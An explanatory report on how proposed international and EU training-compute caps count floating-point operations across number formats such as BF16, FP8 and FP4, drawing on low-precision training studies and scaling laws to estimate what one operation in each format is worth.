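# Counting training operations across number formats in international AI compute caps

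## What a training compute cap counts

A training compute cap limits the amount of arithmetic that a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups have proposed including such a cap in an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, drafted one version, and its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the cap limits arithmetic. Nobody can know what a model can do until it exists, but a developer can estimate the arithmetic before training starts, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

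A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits, or zeros and ones. AI developers once used 32 bits for nearly everything. They have since moved much of the work to 16 bits, then to 8, and some of it to 4, because chips process shorter numbers faster and with less electricity. So the drafters of a cap have to decide whether an operation on two 8-bit numbers counts as much toward the limit as one on two 16-bit numbers.

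Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) on 10 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). The standard estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × 10^24 operations. The chips do 90% of those operations in an 8-bit format and 10% in a 16-bit format. An unweighted count, where every operation counts as one, gives a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under bit-length weighting against a 16-bit reference, each 8-bit operation counts as half, so the total is (0.5 × 5.4 × 10^24) + (0.6 × 10^24) = 3.3 × 10^24. A cap of 5 × 10^24 would therefore forbid the run under the unweighted count and allow it under the weighted one.

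### Operations, totals and rates

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which combines one table of numbers with another. *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) uses an example from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020. One table has a row of 12,288 numbers for each of 2,048 tokens, and the other holds 12,288 × 49,152 parameters. Each entry of the result is the sum of 12,288 products. To compute it, a small circuit on the chip multiplies one pair of numbers at a time and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, and by convention it counts as two operations. A treaty has to state that convention explicitly, because a limit of 10^24 multiply-accumulates allows twice as much computation as a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

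The factor 6 follows from the same example. The full product takes about 1.24 trillion multiply-accumulates, or 2.47 trillion operations. The parameter table holds about 604 million parameters, and 2 × 604 million × 2,048 tokens is also 2.47 trillion, so sending one token through the model takes two operations for each parameter. Training takes more, because after the model makes its prediction, the software works back through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. Patel notes that this backward pass takes two matrix products for every one in the forward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, the other yields the correction for each parameter (the gradient), and each takes as many operations as the forward product. Training therefore takes three products at two operations per parameter, or six operations per parameter for each token.

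The estimate is good but rough. It leaves out the multiplications between tokens in the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, and that work grows with the length of the text. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, which can raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should include only those.

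FLOP counts total operations, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or cluster can perform them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, expresses this rate in units based on NVIDIA's H100 chip. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. This assumes that every chip runs at peak speed the whole time, so a real cluster would take longer. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform the 6 × 10^24 operations in the example in a week.

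A cap on training compute limits the total number of operations, so a developer with a slow cluster can still exceed it given enough time. The number format affects how long that takes. Patel gives the H100 a theoretical maximum of 2,000 trillion operations per second, which is its speed in 8-bit formats. At that speed, 16 chips would pass 10^24 operations on an unweighted count in about one year instead of two.

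### How a number fits into 4, 8 or 16 bits

A number format is the rule by which a fixed number of bits stands for a number. The simplest formats hold integers. INT8 uses its 8 bits for the whole numbers from −128 to 127, and if the software keeps a note that the numbers are really thousandths, the same bits cover −0.128 to 0.127. The steps between neighbouring values stay equally wide all the way along, though, and this gets expensive. Patel works out that a format of this sort would need about 80 bits to hold both a trillion and a trillionth. (INT8 arithmetic is also, strictly speaking, not floating-point arithmetic at all. A cap on "floating-point operations" would miss it unless the drafters defined the term more broadly.)

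Floating-point formats get round the problem by imitating scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. A group of exponent bits gives a power of two, and so fixes the range, meaning how large and how small a number can be. The remaining bits, the mantissa, give the digits that follow "1." and fix the precision in the strict sense, meaning how finely the format separates nearby values. FP32, the 32-bit format that engineers standardised in 1985, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, and a number in it has the value

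± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

Shorter formats follow the same pattern with fewer bits, and most subtract a smaller constant from the exponent. The names of the 8-bit and 4-bit layouts below give the number of exponent and mantissa bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

| Format | Total bits | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Largest value | Next value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
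| FP32 | 32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| INT8 | 8 | whole numbers | 127 | 2 |

Two formats of equal length can thus suit different uses. BF16 keeps the whole range of FP32 but loses precision, while FP16 keeps more precision but has a narrower range. The two FP8 layouts make the same trade-off with fewer bits. Gradients contain more extreme outliers than the other numbers in training, and Patel reported in January 2024 that the gradients of the parameters still needed FP16 or the wide-range E5M2 layout, after attempts to use INT8 for them had failed.

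A format with fewer mantissa bits stores numbers less precisely. For example, 2.6 is 1.3 × 2^1 in binary scientific notation, so every floating-point format stores an exponent of 1 and rounds 1.3 to the nearest value its mantissa can represent.

- BF16 has seven mantissa bits, which cut the stretch from 1 to 2 into 128 steps. The nearest step is 1.296875, and the chip stores 2.59375, an error of 0.24%.
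- FP8 in the E4M3 layout has eight steps. The nearest is 1.25, and the stored number is 2.5, an error of 3.8%.
- FP4 offers only 1 or 1.5. The chip picks 1.5 and stores 3, an error of 15%.

The chip adds up thousands of products and many of the errors cancel, so a 15% error in one number does not make the model 15% worse.

Small numbers are a harder problem, because most values in a neural network lie close to zero and the smallest positive number in FP4 is 0.5. On its own, FP4 would round parameters of 0.026, −0.011, 0.004 and 0.019 all to zero. Block scaling solves this by storing one shared scale factor for a small group of numbers. Dividing the four parameters by a scale factor of 0.005 gives 5.2, −2.2, 0.8 and 3.8, which FP4 rounds to 6, −2, 1 and 4. Multiplying these by the scale factor gives 0.030, −0.010, 0.005 and 0.020, which are roughly the original values. The method works because,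 as Patel observes, neighbouring numbers in a network tend to be of similar size, and where one is much larger than the rest, the rest hardly affect the sum.

The scale factor also takes up storage. In the Microscaling formats that the Open Compute Project, an industry body, published in 2023, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale. With the scale included, "4-bit" numbers take up 4.25 bits each. Anyone who weights operations by bit length has to decide whether to count the extra quarter bit.

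A single operation can also use more than one format. In NVIDIA's recipe for FP8 training, which Patel describes, the chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers but adds the product to a running total kept in a longer format. NVIDIA describes that format as FP32, but Patel says it is somewhat shorter. The total needs the extra bits because it takes in tens of thousands of small additions, each of which would be rounded away in 8 bits. The final update of the parameters also uses a long format, generally FP32, for the same reason. Engineers call this mixed-precision training. The term "8-bit operation" therefore describes the numbers being multiplied and ignores the format of the sum. Total Processing Performance, the US export-control measure of chips, also classifies operations by the format of the numbers being multiplied.

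Developers put up with all this because short formats make chips much faster. According to NVIDIA figures cited by Patel, the speed of a single chip rose a thousandfold in ten years, with number formats accounting for a factor of 16 and the step from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing for only 2.5. Shorter formats help because the work in a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so halving the length cuts it to about a quarter. The work in an adder grows only in proportion to the length, so at 8 bits and below addition starts to account for most of the work, and shortening the format further saves less.

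### One formula with different weights

Every counting rule under discussion is a version of one formula:

count = Σ (w_f × N_f)

Here N_f is the number of operations the training run performs in format f, w_f is the weight of that format, and Σ sums over all the formats in the run. The rules differ only in how they set the weights. The table applies each rule to the run of 6 × 10^24 operations, nine tenths of them in 8-bit formats. The exchange rate of 0.8 is invented for illustration.

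| Rule | Weight of an operation | Count for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted count | 1 in every format | 6 × 10^24 |
| Bit-length weighting | bits ÷ 16, so 1/2 for 8-bit and 1/4 for 4-bit | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Exchange rates | whatever the parties agree for each format, here 0.8 for 8-bit | 4.9 × 10^24 |

The rules all give the same count for a run entirely in 16-bit formats. Their counts differ more as the share of shorter formats grows, by up to a factor of two for a run entirely in 8-bit formats and a factor of four for one entirely in 4-bit formats. Only a rule that uses exchange rates can count operations in two formats of the same length differently.

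Progress in algorithms gives a sense of how large a factor of two is. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and adds that newer data suggest a faster decline. At the threefold rate, a factor of two equals about seven and a half months of progress, and a factor of four about fifteen. So where algorithms keep improving freely, the counting rule matters less than how often the parties revise the cap. The rule would matter much more under a treaty that also restricts research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft does.

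Before the parties can use the weights, they must agree which operations belong to a training run, and the proposals differ on this. Scher and colleagues set separate limits for a model's main training and for post-training, the later work of refining the model. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, instead count data preparation, training and fine-tuning towards one total. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training counts as well. Trial models that people inspected and discarded do not count. Two inspectors using the same weights could still report very different totals for one model if they counted different operations. MIRI concedes that FLOP accounting has technical ambiguities that need more work.

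### Proposed caps and their status

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They admit that nobody knows how much compute that would take, so they set the training cap low out of caution. Developers had already used more than that for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), neither of which was the strongest model of its day. Aguirre proposes a training cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a model may run. He would start with a pause in the United States and then write the limits into an international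 agreement.

Under every rule in the table, the example run exceeds the 10^24 cap and stays far below 10^27. The choice of rule changes whether a run complies only when the run is within a small factor of the cap. But developers who face a cap have an incentive to train close to it, so those are the runs inspectors would argue about.

Some leading AI companies would rather base limits on test results than on compute. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry set thresholds partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token, and partly by other tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wants laws that slow it down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes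 para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Such limits would need no rule for number formats, since a test score counts the same whatever arithmetic was used to train the model. But a developer has to build at least part of a model before anyone can test it, which led MIRI to choose compute. MIRI also warns that a model's prediction error, which perplexity expresses, is a poor guide to its real-world abilities until someone has established how the two are related.

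Governments have not agreed on any cap. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". When the two met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side put that agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

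Trump's remarks leave the prospects unclear. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report in which he said both leaders want regulations. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training compute, and neither government had announced one as of early December 2026. All international caps on training compute are still proposals.

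## How well models train at lower precision

Models train almost as well in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones. In 4-bit formats they come out slightly worse, and closing the gap takes more operations. The number of extra operations determines how much a 4-bit operation is worth relative to a 16-bit one. If a run needs 2 × 10^23 operations in some format to match what 10^23 operations in BF16 would achieve, each of those operations is worth 0.5 BF16 operations. Researchers usually compare models by loss, which is a model's average error when it predicts the next token.

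An "8-bit" or "4-bit" training run always includes some 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, so the comparison is less clear-cut than it sounds.

### One training step

Most of the matrix multiplication takes place in linear layers, which combine the parameters with activations, the intermediate numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes how these layers worked when the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens using NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. One training step for a typical linear layer goes as follows.

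1. The software keeps a master copy of the parameters in FP32. It rounds a copy of them to 4 bits, rounds the incoming activations to 4 bits too, and the chip multiplies the two tables. The result of this forward product comes out in BF16 or FP32.
2. In the backward pass, the error reaches the layer in the form of gradients. The chip multiplies the 4-bit gradients by the 4-bit parameters, which gives the gradients for the layer before.
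3. The chip multiplies the same gradients by the activations from the forward pass. This gives a correction for each parameter, and the software adds up the corrections in FP32.
4. The optimizer, the procedure that turns corrections into changes, updates the master copy in FP32.

Without the FP32 master copy, rounding would erase small changes to the parameters. In BF16, a parameter of 1 that should increase by 0.001 would round back to 1 at every step.

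The forward matrix product accounts for a third of the arithmetic and the two backward products for the rest. The optimizer's share is negligible. Each step in NVIDIA's run covered about 6 million tokens, so the matrix products took some 36 million operations per parameter, while the optimizer's update took perhaps a couple of dozen.

NVIDIA kept the first two and the last eight of the model's 62 blocks of layers in BF16. For comparison, it also trained the same model in FP8, with three blocks left in BF16.

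| Part of the step | "4-bit" run | "8-bit" run |
|---|---|---|
| The three products in most linear layers | NVFP4, in 52 of 62 blocks | FP8 (E4M3), in 59 of 62 blocks |
| The same products in the other linear layers | BF16, in 10 blocks | BF16, in 3 blocks |
| Attention products, embeddings, output layer, normalisation | BF16 or FP32 | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master parameters, summed corrections, optimizer | FP32 | FP32 |

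So the 4-bit run did at most about 84% of its work in 4 bits, and the 8-bit run did at most about 95% in 8 bits. The true shares are lower because the attention products and the output layer also involve many multiplications. An inspector would need a breakdown by layer to fill in N_f in the counting formula.

### What goes wrong with few bits

The simplest failures are overflow and underflow. A number larger than the format's maximum overflows, and the chip reduces it to the maximum. A number much smaller than the format's smallest value underflows to zero. Scale factors help with both, but the largest number in a group sets the scale for the whole group, so one outlier can make all the others underflow to zero.

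Smaller groups limit the rounding error. NVFP4 uses groups of 16 numbers, half the size of those in MXFP4, the 4-bit Microscaling format, and its scale factors are finer. MXFP4 scale factors must be powers of two, and NVIDIA normally rounds them up to avoid overflow. For example, if a group's largest number is 3.3 and it also contains 1.2, the ideal scale factor is 3.3 ÷ 6 = 0.55. MXFP4 has to use 1, so it stores the two numbers as 3 and 1, with errors of 9% and 17%. NVFP4 keeps its scale factor in FP8, where the nearest value is 0.5625. It stores 6 and 2, which stand for 3.375 and 1.125, with errors of 2% and 6%. (NVFP4 adds a second scale factor for the whole table, which this example ignores.) NVFP4 needs more storage, at 4.5 bits per number including the scale factor, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

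Another remedy, the Hadamard rotation, spreads an outlier over its neighbours before rounding. The software replaces 16 numbers with 16 different sums and differences of them, each divided by 4. If one number is 8 and the other 15 are 0, the result is 16 numbers of size 2, so the scale factor can be four times smaller. The software rotates both tables, and the rotations cancel out when the chip multiplies the tables together. The method adds 16 multiply-accumulates for each number, which is few compared with the thousands of products that then use the number. NVIDIA used the rotation only for the product that yields the parameter corrections, because using it for the other two products made a smaller test model worse.

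Rounding can also be biased. Suppose a thousand gradients each have a scaled value of 0.2. The nearest FP4 values are 0 and 0.5, so ordinary rounding turns every gradient into 0, and their sum is 0 instead of 200. Stochastic rounding randomly picks 0.5 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise, so the results average about 0.2 and their sum is close to 200. But the individual errors are larger, so the method suits gradients and harms the forward pass. When NVIDIA applied it to activations or parameters in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling.

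Even with these remedies, NVIDIA's runs diverged whenever every linear layer used FP4. The final layers caused the divergence, so the company left them in BF16. It also tested the remedies by removing them one at a time from the 12-billion-parameter run after 3.43 trillion tokens, and each removal raised the loss.

### Results in 8 bits

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024. *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) attributes that model's efficiency partly to 8-bit training. NVIDIA modelled its own FP8 run on DeepSeek's method, with one scale factor for each 128 × 128 square of parameters and one for every 128 activations or gradients. The run used E4M3 for all 8-bit numbers, including gradients. Scaling in such small groups seems to have removed the need, reported by Patel, for a format with a wider range.

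In September 2025, NVIDIA described FP8 training as "widely adopted". It is hard to tell from these studies how much FP8 raises loss, because they use it as the baseline. NVIDIA compared its 4-bit run with an FP8 run, and Castro and colleagues treat FP8 as lossless.

Models can also train well with integer formats. The SwitchBack method does the forward product and one backward product in INT8 and leaves the parameter corrections in 16 bits. According to Castro and colleagues, image-and-text models trained this way came within 0.1% of full-precision accuracy. *Jetfire* (2024) moved all three products to INT8, with a separate scale factor for each small block of the table, and kept the data in 8 bits between operations. Castro and colleagues report that it matched the accuracy of FP16 training and ran about 40% faster. Earlier attempts to use INT8 gradients had failed, and block scaling again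 solved the problem. None of these accounts gives a loss gap, so they support a worth near 1 for INT8 but not an exact figure.

### Results in 4 bits

NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run is the largest test of 4-bit training covered here with a known token count and loss gap. It took 7.2 × 10^23 operations by the standard formula, slightly under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24. NVIDIA estimates that training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of times that cap.

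The 4-bit run's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 run's for the first 8 trillion tokens. Then NVIDIA began to lower the learning rate (the size of the changes made to the model at each step), as developers do near the end of training, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5%.

The two models performed similarly on tests of ability. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, against 62.62% for the FP8 model. It did better on one mathematics test (92.3% against 89.1% on GSM8k) and worse on another (81.5% against 83.3% on MATH). Coding was the only area where it did worse on both tests, by about three points on average, and NVIDIA suspects that this gap is noise. Differences of two or three points in both directions suggest that the tests are too coarse to detect a 1.5% gap in loss, so the loss is the better measure for setting a rate. Judged by the test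 scores alone, a 4-bit operation would count for nearly as much as an 8-bit one.

The gap also depends on when in training the low-precision arithmetic happens. When NVIDIA switched both passes to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, for the last 18% of training, the gap to FP8 disappeared. Switching only the forward pass moved 6% of the run's arithmetic to BF16 and cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. A BF16 operation near the end of training is therefore worth far more than one near the beginning, and any single number for a format averages over this difference.

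NVIDIA compared two 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, on a model with 8 billion parameters. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. The MXFP4 run needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match the NVFP4 run's loss at 1 trillion. One MXFP4 operation was therefore equivalent to 1 ÷ 1.36, or 0.74, of an NVFP4 operation, although both formats have 4 bits.

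Better software has since narrowed the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best remedies from several groups and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. An 8-billion-parameter model finished less than 1.2% above BF16, an improvement of 0.24 percentage points over NVIDIA's 2025 method. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which used only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, finished less than 0.81% above BF16, an improvement of 0.36 points.

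Both models kept the last 15% of their layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues moved every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model to NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. This makes it hard to set an exchange rate between formats from short experiments.

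Other results from 2026 support this. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a gap of 0.94% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model after 60 billion tokens, which better handling of outliers cut to 0.59%. The paper also covers post-training, which some proposed treaties cap separately. Reinforcement learning with NVFP4 for training and FP8 for generating the model's answers came within 2% of a run entirely in BF16.

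*Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares the usual 4-bit layout, E2M1, with E1M2, which has one fewer exponent bit and one more mantissa bit. The experiments extend to a mixture-of-experts model with 124 billion parameters. Runs in E1M2 stayed closer to BF16, but there was a measurable gap with both layouts.

### Scaling laws for precision

None of the runs with a published token count reached a cap of 10^24, so a treaty's drafters would have to extrapolate. Researchers do this with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and use to estimate the loss of larger ones. The usual form is

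loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. More parameters and more tokens each lower the loss, down to a floor of E.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, extended the formula to short formats. They trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. Low precision, they found, acts much as if the model had lost some of its parameters. In place of N they put an effective parameter count:

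N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3

P is the number of bits, and γ is a constant for how sensitive the model is to rounding. The bracket is cubed because three things were rounded (parameters, activations and the stored numbers used in attention), and each separately reduces the number of parameters the model can effectively use. If P is large, the bracket is close to 1 and the model can use nearly all its parameters.

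The effective count translates directly into a worth per operation. Training arithmetic is proportional to N, so if a low-precision model performs like a BF16 model with 70% of its parameters on the same tokens, each of its operations is worth 0.7. Kumar and colleagues charge for arithmetic in proportion to P, and on that basis they find the best precision to be 7 to 8 bits. At a fixed cost and a fixed number of tokens, N shrinks as P grows, so the best P is the one that maximises (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3 / P. The maximum lies at P = 1.9γ, which puts γ at about 4. The formula then gives

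- 16 bits: (1 − e^(−4))^3 = 0.95
- 8 bits: (1 − e^(−2))^3 = 0.65
- 4 bits: (1 − e^(−1))^3 = 0.25

Relative to 16 bits, an 8-bit operation is worth 0.68 and a 4-bit operation 0.27.

These figures are almost certainly too low for modern methods. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to integer formats, using a single scale factor for a whole table of activations and none of the special techniques for 4-bit training. They rounded only the forward pass. When they tested floating-point formats on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, the losses were somewhat lower than the formula predicted. They call their trends "suggestive rather than prescriptive", which seems right.

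A group at the Chinese company Tencent and several universities fitted a formula to floating-point formats in particular. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) rests on 366 runs, most of them with 41 to 679 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens. The formula adds a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log2(G) / (c × (X + 0.5)^3.19 × (M + 0.5)^2.95)

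Here X and M are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, G is the number of values that share a scale factor, and c is a constant. The fitted values of α and β are 0.237 and 0.516. Larger groups raise the penalty. Extra bits reduce it steeply, and exponent bits have a slightly larger effect than mantissa bits.

For a model trained on 100 billion tokens with 128 values per group, the FP4 (E2M1) penalty is 6.9% of the term A / N^α. To raise the loss by the same amount by removing parameters, a developer would have to cut them to 1.069^(−1/0.237), or about 75%, of the original number. An FP4 operation is then worth 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.996 for FP8 (E4M3), which is nearly lossless.

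Because the penalty grows with D, the worth falls as training gets longer. At 1 trillion tokens, it is 0.42 for FP4 but still 0.99 for FP8. According to the formula, extra data eventually harms the model. A model with 1 billion parameters would reach that point at 0.4 trillion tokens in FP4, 27 trillion in FP8, and 1,730 trillion in BF16.

The formula does badly when checked against NVIDIA's long run. For 12 billion parameters and groups of 16, it puts the point of harm at about 1.2 trillion tokens and the gap to BF16 after 10 trillion at about 5.5%. NVIDIA measured a gap to FP8 of slightly more than 1.5%. The Tencent group used plain rounding to the nearest value, without rotation or stochastic rounding, though its test was easier than NVIDIA's in that it rounded only one of the two tables in each product. The formula may describe plain rounding well enough, but it is a poor guide to what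 a developer with good software can do at 10 trillion tokens.

Castro and colleagues model rounding in the forward pass as reducing the effective number of parameters, as before, and rounding in the backward pass as reducing the effective number of tokens. Their method, Quartet, uses MXFP4 for all three products in every linear layer. On models with 30 million parameters, it retains 64% of the effective parameters and 94% of the effective tokens. Multiplying the two gives a worth of 0.60 relative to FP8. On an NVIDIA RTX 5090, a Quartet training step ran up to 1.8 times as fast as one in FP8. At that speed, a developer who pays by the hour gets slightly more training for the same money than with FP8 (0.60 × 1.8 = 1.08).

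Rival methods measured in the same way differ widely. An older integer method, LUQ-INT4, retains 50% of the parameters and 15% of the tokens, so its operations are worth 0.08. Jetfire, which works well in INT8, retains 1% of the parameters and 7% of the tokens when adapted to FP4, so its operations are worth practically nothing. Because an operation's worth depends on the training method as well as the format, an exchange rate for FP4 is really a rate for FP4 with the best software known at the time.

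The best precision for training has changed with the software. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits, and the Tencent group put it at 4 to 8. *QuEST* (2025), which uses a better rounding method in the forward pass, puts it at about 4.

Researchers also disagree about whether the 4-bit penalty grows or shrinks with scale. Under the Tencent formula, the penalty nearly doubles if parameters and tokens both grow tenfold. But *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* reports that the gap to BF16 shrank as training compute increased across a series of models from 10 million to 324 million parameters. Theory cannot settle the question yet. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), an early attempt at a theory, calls the understanding of low-precision scaling "predominantly empirical".

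### Training in 4 bits and compressing to 4 bits

Many developers publish 4-bit versions of their models, but these are little evidence of how the models were trained. Anyone can round a finished model's parameters to save memory, so a 4-bit model may have been trained entirely in BF16. The rounding adds hardly any arithmetic.

Kumar and colleagues found that compressing a trained model does more damage the more tokens per parameter it was trained on, so beyond some point further training makes the compressed model worse. Models trained in low precision from the start lost less when compressed.

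Quantization-aware training rounds the parameters throughout training so that the model learns to work with rounded values, but in the common version the chip still multiplies in 16 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits an effective parameter count for this case. Its results describe how good the compressed model will be, but they don't show how much a low-precision operation should count, because the run contains few or none. A treaty that classed such a run as "1-bit" would badly undercount its compute.

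### What one operation is worth

The 8-billion-parameter runs give a rough estimate of how much an NVFP4 operation is worth relative to a BF16 one. With MXFP4, reducing the loss by one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing the 1.5-point gap between NVFP4 and BF16 would take 1.36^1.5 = 1.59 times as many tokens, so the average operation in the NVFP4 run is worth 1 ÷ 1.59 = 0.63 BF16 operations. But about 15% of the layers were in BF16. If their operations count as 1, the 4-bit ones count as (0.63 − 0.15) ÷ 0.85 = 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.64 for the improved method of Agrusa and colleagues.

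This calculation assumes that every percentage point requires the same number of extra tokens and that 15% of the layers do 15% of the arithmetic. Neither is exactly true, so the estimates could easily be off by a tenth. For the mixture-of-experts model, the calculation also uses a figure for extra tokens per percentage point that NVIDIA measured on a different kind of model.

Most figures in the table come from fitted formulas or from the conversion above, and all of them come from training runs far smaller than those at the frontier.

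| Format | Worth of one operation (BF16 = 1) | Scale of the measurement | Source and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0.96 to 1.00 | Up to 679 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, extended by formula to 10 trillion | *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*; rounds only one table in each product |
| INT8, coarse scaling | 0.66 to 0.72 | 30 to 220 million parameters, up to 26 billion tokens | Kumar and colleagues; rounds only the forward pass |
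| INT8, block scaling | Close to 1 | Various smaller models | *Jetfire*; accuracy only, no loss gap |
| NVFP4 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | NVIDIA, Agrusa and colleagues; converted from loss gaps |
| NVFP4, mixture of experts | About 0.74 | 30 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Agrusa and colleagues; converted at a borrowed price |
| MXFP4 | 0.36 | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | NVIDIA; converted from loss gaps |
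| MXFP4 with Quartet | 0.60 | 30 million parameters | Castro and colleagues; relative to FP8, very small models |
| FP4 (E2M1), plain rounding | 0.75 at 100 billion tokens, 0.42 at 1 trillion | Up to 679 million parameters, with the second figure extended by formula | *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*; rounds only one table in each product |
| INT4 | 0.08 to 0.30 | 30 to 220 million parameters | Castro and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues; older methods |

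## Counting every operation as one

The simplest counting rule sets every weight in the formula to one, so 10^24 operations in FP4 count as much toward a cap as 10^24 operations in FP32. Regulators already use this unweighted count, though so far only to decide which developers have extra duties.

### Who uses the rule

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that puts such a model on the market must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act has no rule on number formats, but under paragraph 125 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of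 Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

AI developers recommend the same rule. The first industry principle in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute is to count every numerical operation equally, whatever its precision. The Forum argues that the "primary driver of capabilities is the total number of operations". It cites "expert consensus" for its principles and gives no data. Developers who train in short formats would report smaller totals if those formats counted for less, so self-interest probably doesn't explain the recommendation.

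Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give a fuller argument in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study they wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Centre publishes it as their opinion, not its own. They write that halving the bit length typically doubles a chip's speed, but that an FP32 model performs only marginally better than an FP16 model at an equal number of operations. Their annex extends the claim to FP8. On this view, a shorter format lets a developer reach a given number of operations sooner but has little effect on how well the resulting model performs.

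When every operation counts as one, the number format matters only if a developer estimates the total from chip time, because that estimate depends on the chips' peak speed. Suppose 1,000 H100s train in FP8 for 30 days at 40% of their peak. Each chip's 8-bit peak is 2,000 trillion operations per second, so the run performs 2.1 × 10^24 operations. A developer who mistakenly used the 16-bit peak of 990 trillion would report about half as many.

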